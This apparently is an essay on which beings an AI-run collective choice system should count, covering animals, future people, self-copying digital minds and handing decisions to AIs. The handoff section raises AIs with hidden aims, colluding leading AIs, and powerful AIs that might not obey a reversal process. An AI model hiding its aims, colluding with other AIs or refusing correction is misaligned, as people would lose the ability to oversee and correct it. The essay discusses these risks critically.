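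A system that counts everyone alive gives people a reason to consider killing others. Baum imagines one country that spends its money on AI research and another that spends it on weapons. The first builds a very powerful AI that gives standing to every living human. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the survivors' values. Baum thinks the general prohibition on murder makes this less likely, but control of a superintelligent AI might tempt a state to ignore that prohibition.

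Past killings bias a count of living people's values. Indigenous peoples are now a small minority in the Americas, partly because of genocide, so an AI that gives every living person an equal say gives the conquerors' descendants extra influence. Baum observes that Indigenous peoples tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do, so this could change what the AI chooses. Correcting for the lost population would be hard because nobody knows how large it would be without the genocide. Imported diseases might have killed many people even if the Europeans had meant no harm.

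A rule that counts all living adults doesn't itself make it wrong to kill one of them, since the dead person no longer counts. Designers therefore need a standard from outside the rule to separate bad ways of changing who is counted, such as murder, from good ones, such as campaigning for women's suffrage. Baum suggests, among other options, a hybrid in which an AI mainly maximises the total welfare of beings that can feel, and follows collective choice wherever that wouldn't reduce welfare much. This would make murder less rewarding, but the designers would be imposing their own view of what matters, which collective choice was supposed to avoid.

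### Those who cannot speak for themselves

An animal without standing depends entirely on people who care about it. Giving it standing removes this dependence under some rules but not others. Suppose the cruel farms hold 10 pigs, and each loses 50 points from the cruelty. A rule that adds up everyone's losses would close the farms even if no human objected, because the pigs' 500 points outweigh the 75 points lost by closing them. Under majority rule, the 10 pigs and the 25 human objectors have only 35 votes against 75, and there would have to be 51 pigs for their side to win.

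Counting the pigs would also require working out what they want. Baum notes that cows and frogs can't answer questionnaires, and that interpreting their behaviour or brain scans is a major challenge. The usual substitute is a *proxy*, a person who votes on another's behalf, but the result then depends on who chooses the proxy. A proxy chosen by the farmers might report that the pigs are content, while letting the 25 choose might give them ten extra votes on all other questions.

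Children raise a milder version of the problem. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and Baum thinks excluding them may not matter hugely as long as their parents are counted. But counting parents may not protect a girl among the 25 who hates the custom if her parents support it.

Designers might also want to exclude people with cruel preferences, as some democracies exclude convicted criminals. This would keep out fanatics who want heretics tortured. But Baum warns that ideas about madness have changed dramatically over time, and a majority that thought the custom was a sign of illness could use the same power to exclude the 25.

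### Future people

Kosoy left people born later out of her bargaining proposal because, she said, the AI has access only to existing people and its builders need only existing people to agree to the launch. Later generations would have to rely on existing people to care about them.

Her critic replied that treating future people well might include giving them a say. Suppose 90 per cent of the first participants want to bargain again later, with new people included, but the other 10 per cent will accept this only if they keep their power. Kosoy answered that the 10 per cent would keep their 10 per cent of the power forever. She wanted their agreement, thought this drawback acceptable, and doubted that any workable alternative would avoid even bigger problems.

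The critic worried about what would happen if the bargaining were repeated. Suppose that in every generation, a tenth of the shared power passes to someone who refuses to share it. After n generations, the fraction still shared is 0.9^n. The refusers hold more than half of all power after seven generations and about 90 per cent after 22, even though nine people in ten wanted to share in each generation. Kosoy replied that her bargain happens only once. The critic eventually dropped the point, reasoning that if a better arrangement existed, the first bargain should already produce it.

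A single bargain suits a minority that exists at the start and distrusts the future, because it can insist on keeping its share no matter how small a part of the population it becomes. A minority that forms later gets whatever the first participants choose to leave it.

Counting future people directly has the opposite problem. Baum notes that Earth will stay habitable for a few billion years, so future people could vastly outnumber the living and outvote them on everything. Nobody can ask them what they want, so their proxies would hold the real power. Which people will exist also depends on the decision itself. For example, many Americans oppose using technology to enhance people, so an AI that counted only present humans might prevent enhanced people from existing. An AI that also counted enhanced people would have to weigh their wish to exist.

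### Voters who can copy themselves

Nobody knows whether digital minds, meaning conscious AIs, are possible. If they are, people could create as many as they could afford to run. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines what would happen if such minds had stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has. According to the *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, they could be much better than people at turning resources into wellbeing, and much more numerous because they would take so little time to create. If each digital mind had a vote, humans would become a tiny minority of voters unless they changed or abandoned democracy.

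Goldstein and Salib treat this as a version of the tyranny of the majority. Human parents have little control over their children's politics, but someone who creates an AI can adjust its preferences precisely. Whoever bought the most computing power could then get the most votes.

To see how much copying this would take, suppose a faction makes up a share a of the population and there are m of each member, counting the original. If everybody else stays single and each individual has one vote, the faction wins when

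m > (1 − a) / a.

This is the same threshold that applied to strength of preference when adding up points. The 25 would need four of each member, giving them 100 votes against 75. One person among 8 billion would need about 8 billion copies, which would take only 33 days if the number doubled every day and there were enough computers.

The 75 can also copy themselves, which is a bigger danger to the 25. The table shows what happens if each of the 75 makes three copies with the same preferences, which brings the larger group to 300 members.

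| Protection | With 75 and 25 | With 300 and 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up strength of preference | Custom continues: 250 points against 75 | Ban: 300 points against 250 |
| Proportional division of the distant units | 25 units to purpose B | About 8 units to purpose B |
| Drawing one person by lot | 25% chance of keeping the custom | About 8% chance of keeping the custom |
| A right to the custom | Custom continues | Custom continues, unless voters can repeal the right |

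Denying AIs the vote would prevent this, but it might be a serious injustice. Baum compares disenfranchising AIs merely because they would win to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority. Yampolskiy proposes not building machines that deserve standing. Baum replies that this could mean giving up some of the most capable AIs.

### Limits on copying, fixed votes and guaranteed domains

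Goldstein and Salib suggest several restrictions. The law could limit how fast AIs reproduce, or require new AIs' political views to vary at random so that their creators couldn't count on their support. It could cap AIs' combined share of the vote. It could also deny the vote to an AI that only does what a particular person wants, since its vote would duplicate that person's.

A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy in a world where people can copy their minds, argues that strict limits on copying would lead to a huge disenfranchised majority or an illegal underworld of copies, because anyone rich enough to run copies will probably want to make them. Limits on reproduction are also easy to abuse. Baum notes that many countries have forcibly sterilised people to keep certain groups small. Even a fair limit would stop a shrinking religious group from rebuilding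 its numbers.

Another option is to fix each vote to an original person and divide it among that person's copies. The 300 members of the larger group would have a quarter of a vote each, or 75 votes in total, so nobody would gain votes by copying and there would be less need to limit it. This works less well for new minds that aren't copies of anybody. If they get full votes, people who want more votes will create them instead of copies, but if they get none, most of the population may eventually have no say. Even among copies, one person who never copied himself would have as much influence as a million copies of his neighbour. The US Senate has a similar imbalance, because every state has two senators regardless of its population.

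A *guaranteed domain* reserves resources, rather than votes, for a group, whatever the rest of the population decides. The summary of Shulman and Bostrom's paper describes a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans keep 0.01 per cent. The digital minds would give up almost nothing. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, as Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate, humans would keep two million of them, or one for every 4,000 people alive today.

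A domain seems the best of these remedies for the 25, since their custom and their distant units would be safe no matter how many copies the 75 made. But like any partition, it doesn't help animals across the border, or minds that an owner creates inside his own domain. If members vote on a domain's internal affairs, they would still need rules about copying there, and someone would have to defend the domain against a much larger population.

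### Handing decisions to AI

Some people would welcome being outvoted by AIs. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AIs that keep examining moral arguments and change their values in response should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog was a visiting scholar at Forethought and wrote the essay as a personal view. Before handing over, people would need strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims, were good at philosophy and had made good decisions in lower-stakes roles, such as running a company. People could hand over decisions by giving digital minds political rights, which would let them make nearly all decisions once there were enough of them.

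Bentham's Bulldog gives three replies to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans. First, almost all future minds will probably be digital, so keeping humans in charge could exclude far more beings. Second, humans could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources while AIs decided what to do with the rest. Third, good decisions may matter more than who makes them, since few people object to denying children the vote.

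A commenter on the essay distinguished control over your own life from control over society. Most people already have little control over society, and might live more freely under a benevolent AI. But the commenter thought humans might not notice any difference between rule by a single AI and an electorate that was 99 per cent AI. Bentham's Bulldog replied that any one person's influence is already close to zero in a large democracy. That is true of individuals, but a minority that makes up a quarter of the electorate can often win concessions by voting as a group. A quarter of humans probably couldn't if humans were only 1 per cent of the electorate.

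Another commenter pointed out that companies and states can rewrite the AIs they control. A company could build virtuous AIs, wait for people to give them power, and then change their values. Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring leading AIs from different companies to agree on a plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion. The commenter thought a conspiracy could still manipulate all of them. This is a serious objection because whoever gained control of the AIs would control almost everything.

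The proposal would clearly help unpopular minorities, because the AIs would judge an argument by its quality and not by how many people supported it. But it wouldn't settle the dispute between the 75 and the 25, because humans would still run the solar system, and the 75 could ban the custom and keep the farms open there. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that serious moral errors may continue there in exchange for better decisions everywhere else.

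### Permanent or open to change

A guaranteed domain protects a minority only as long as nobody can abolish it. The same is true of limits on copying and rights to a custom, so the designers of these protections have to decide whether later voters may change them.

The best argument for making protections permanent is that minorities need them most when a majority wants to remove them, as when California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. Even a small annual risk of repeal becomes a near certainty over very long periods. If a protection has a 1 per cent chance of repeal each year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Voters might later restore a protection for a religious rite, but by then there might be nobody left who remembers how to perform it.

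Many of Goldstein and Salib's rules about AI voters would need this kind of protection, because otherwise a faction that manufactured a majority could repeal the rules against doing so. They think everyone has reason to agree to such protection in advance, because a race to create voters would be costly and unpredictable, and could destroy the benefits of democracy that all sides share.

The best argument for keeping protections open to change is that the people who write them may be badly wrong. The US Constitution forbade any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Slave owners were also a minority, and this clause protected their privilege. Bentham's Bulldog asks readers to imagine the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. An AI could enforce such a choice for much longer than any army. Goldstein and Salib note that contracts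 and laws already let people make commitments of varying strength and length, and see no clear reason people would prefer much longer ones backed by AI.

Mistakes about who counts are especially dangerous to make permanent, because those wrongly left out cannot vote against them. Women gained the vote because men were able to change the rules. If the 100 people had permanently guaranteed a right to farm as they liked before anyone thought pigs counted, they could not close the farms later, whatever they learned about pigs.

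Bentham's Bulldog wants a legal process that would let humans reverse any early handover to AI. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if AIs much more powerful than humans agree to obey.

One compromise would let later voters give standing to new groups but never take it away. That would have worked well for women and might work for animals. With digital minds it could be a disaster, because a faction that briefly won power could give the vote to a billion copies of itself, and nobody could ever take it away.

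The society could instead allow a protection to change only if the people it protects agree. The 25 could give up their right if they stopped caring about the custom, but the 75 couldn't take it from them. Under a similar rule in the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. That rule protects small states well, but it also lets them keep an advantage that most Americans might want to end. A consent rule would also need a secure definition of who belongs to the protected group. If anyone could join the 25, then 26 of the 75 could sign up, outvote the original members and consent to the ban.
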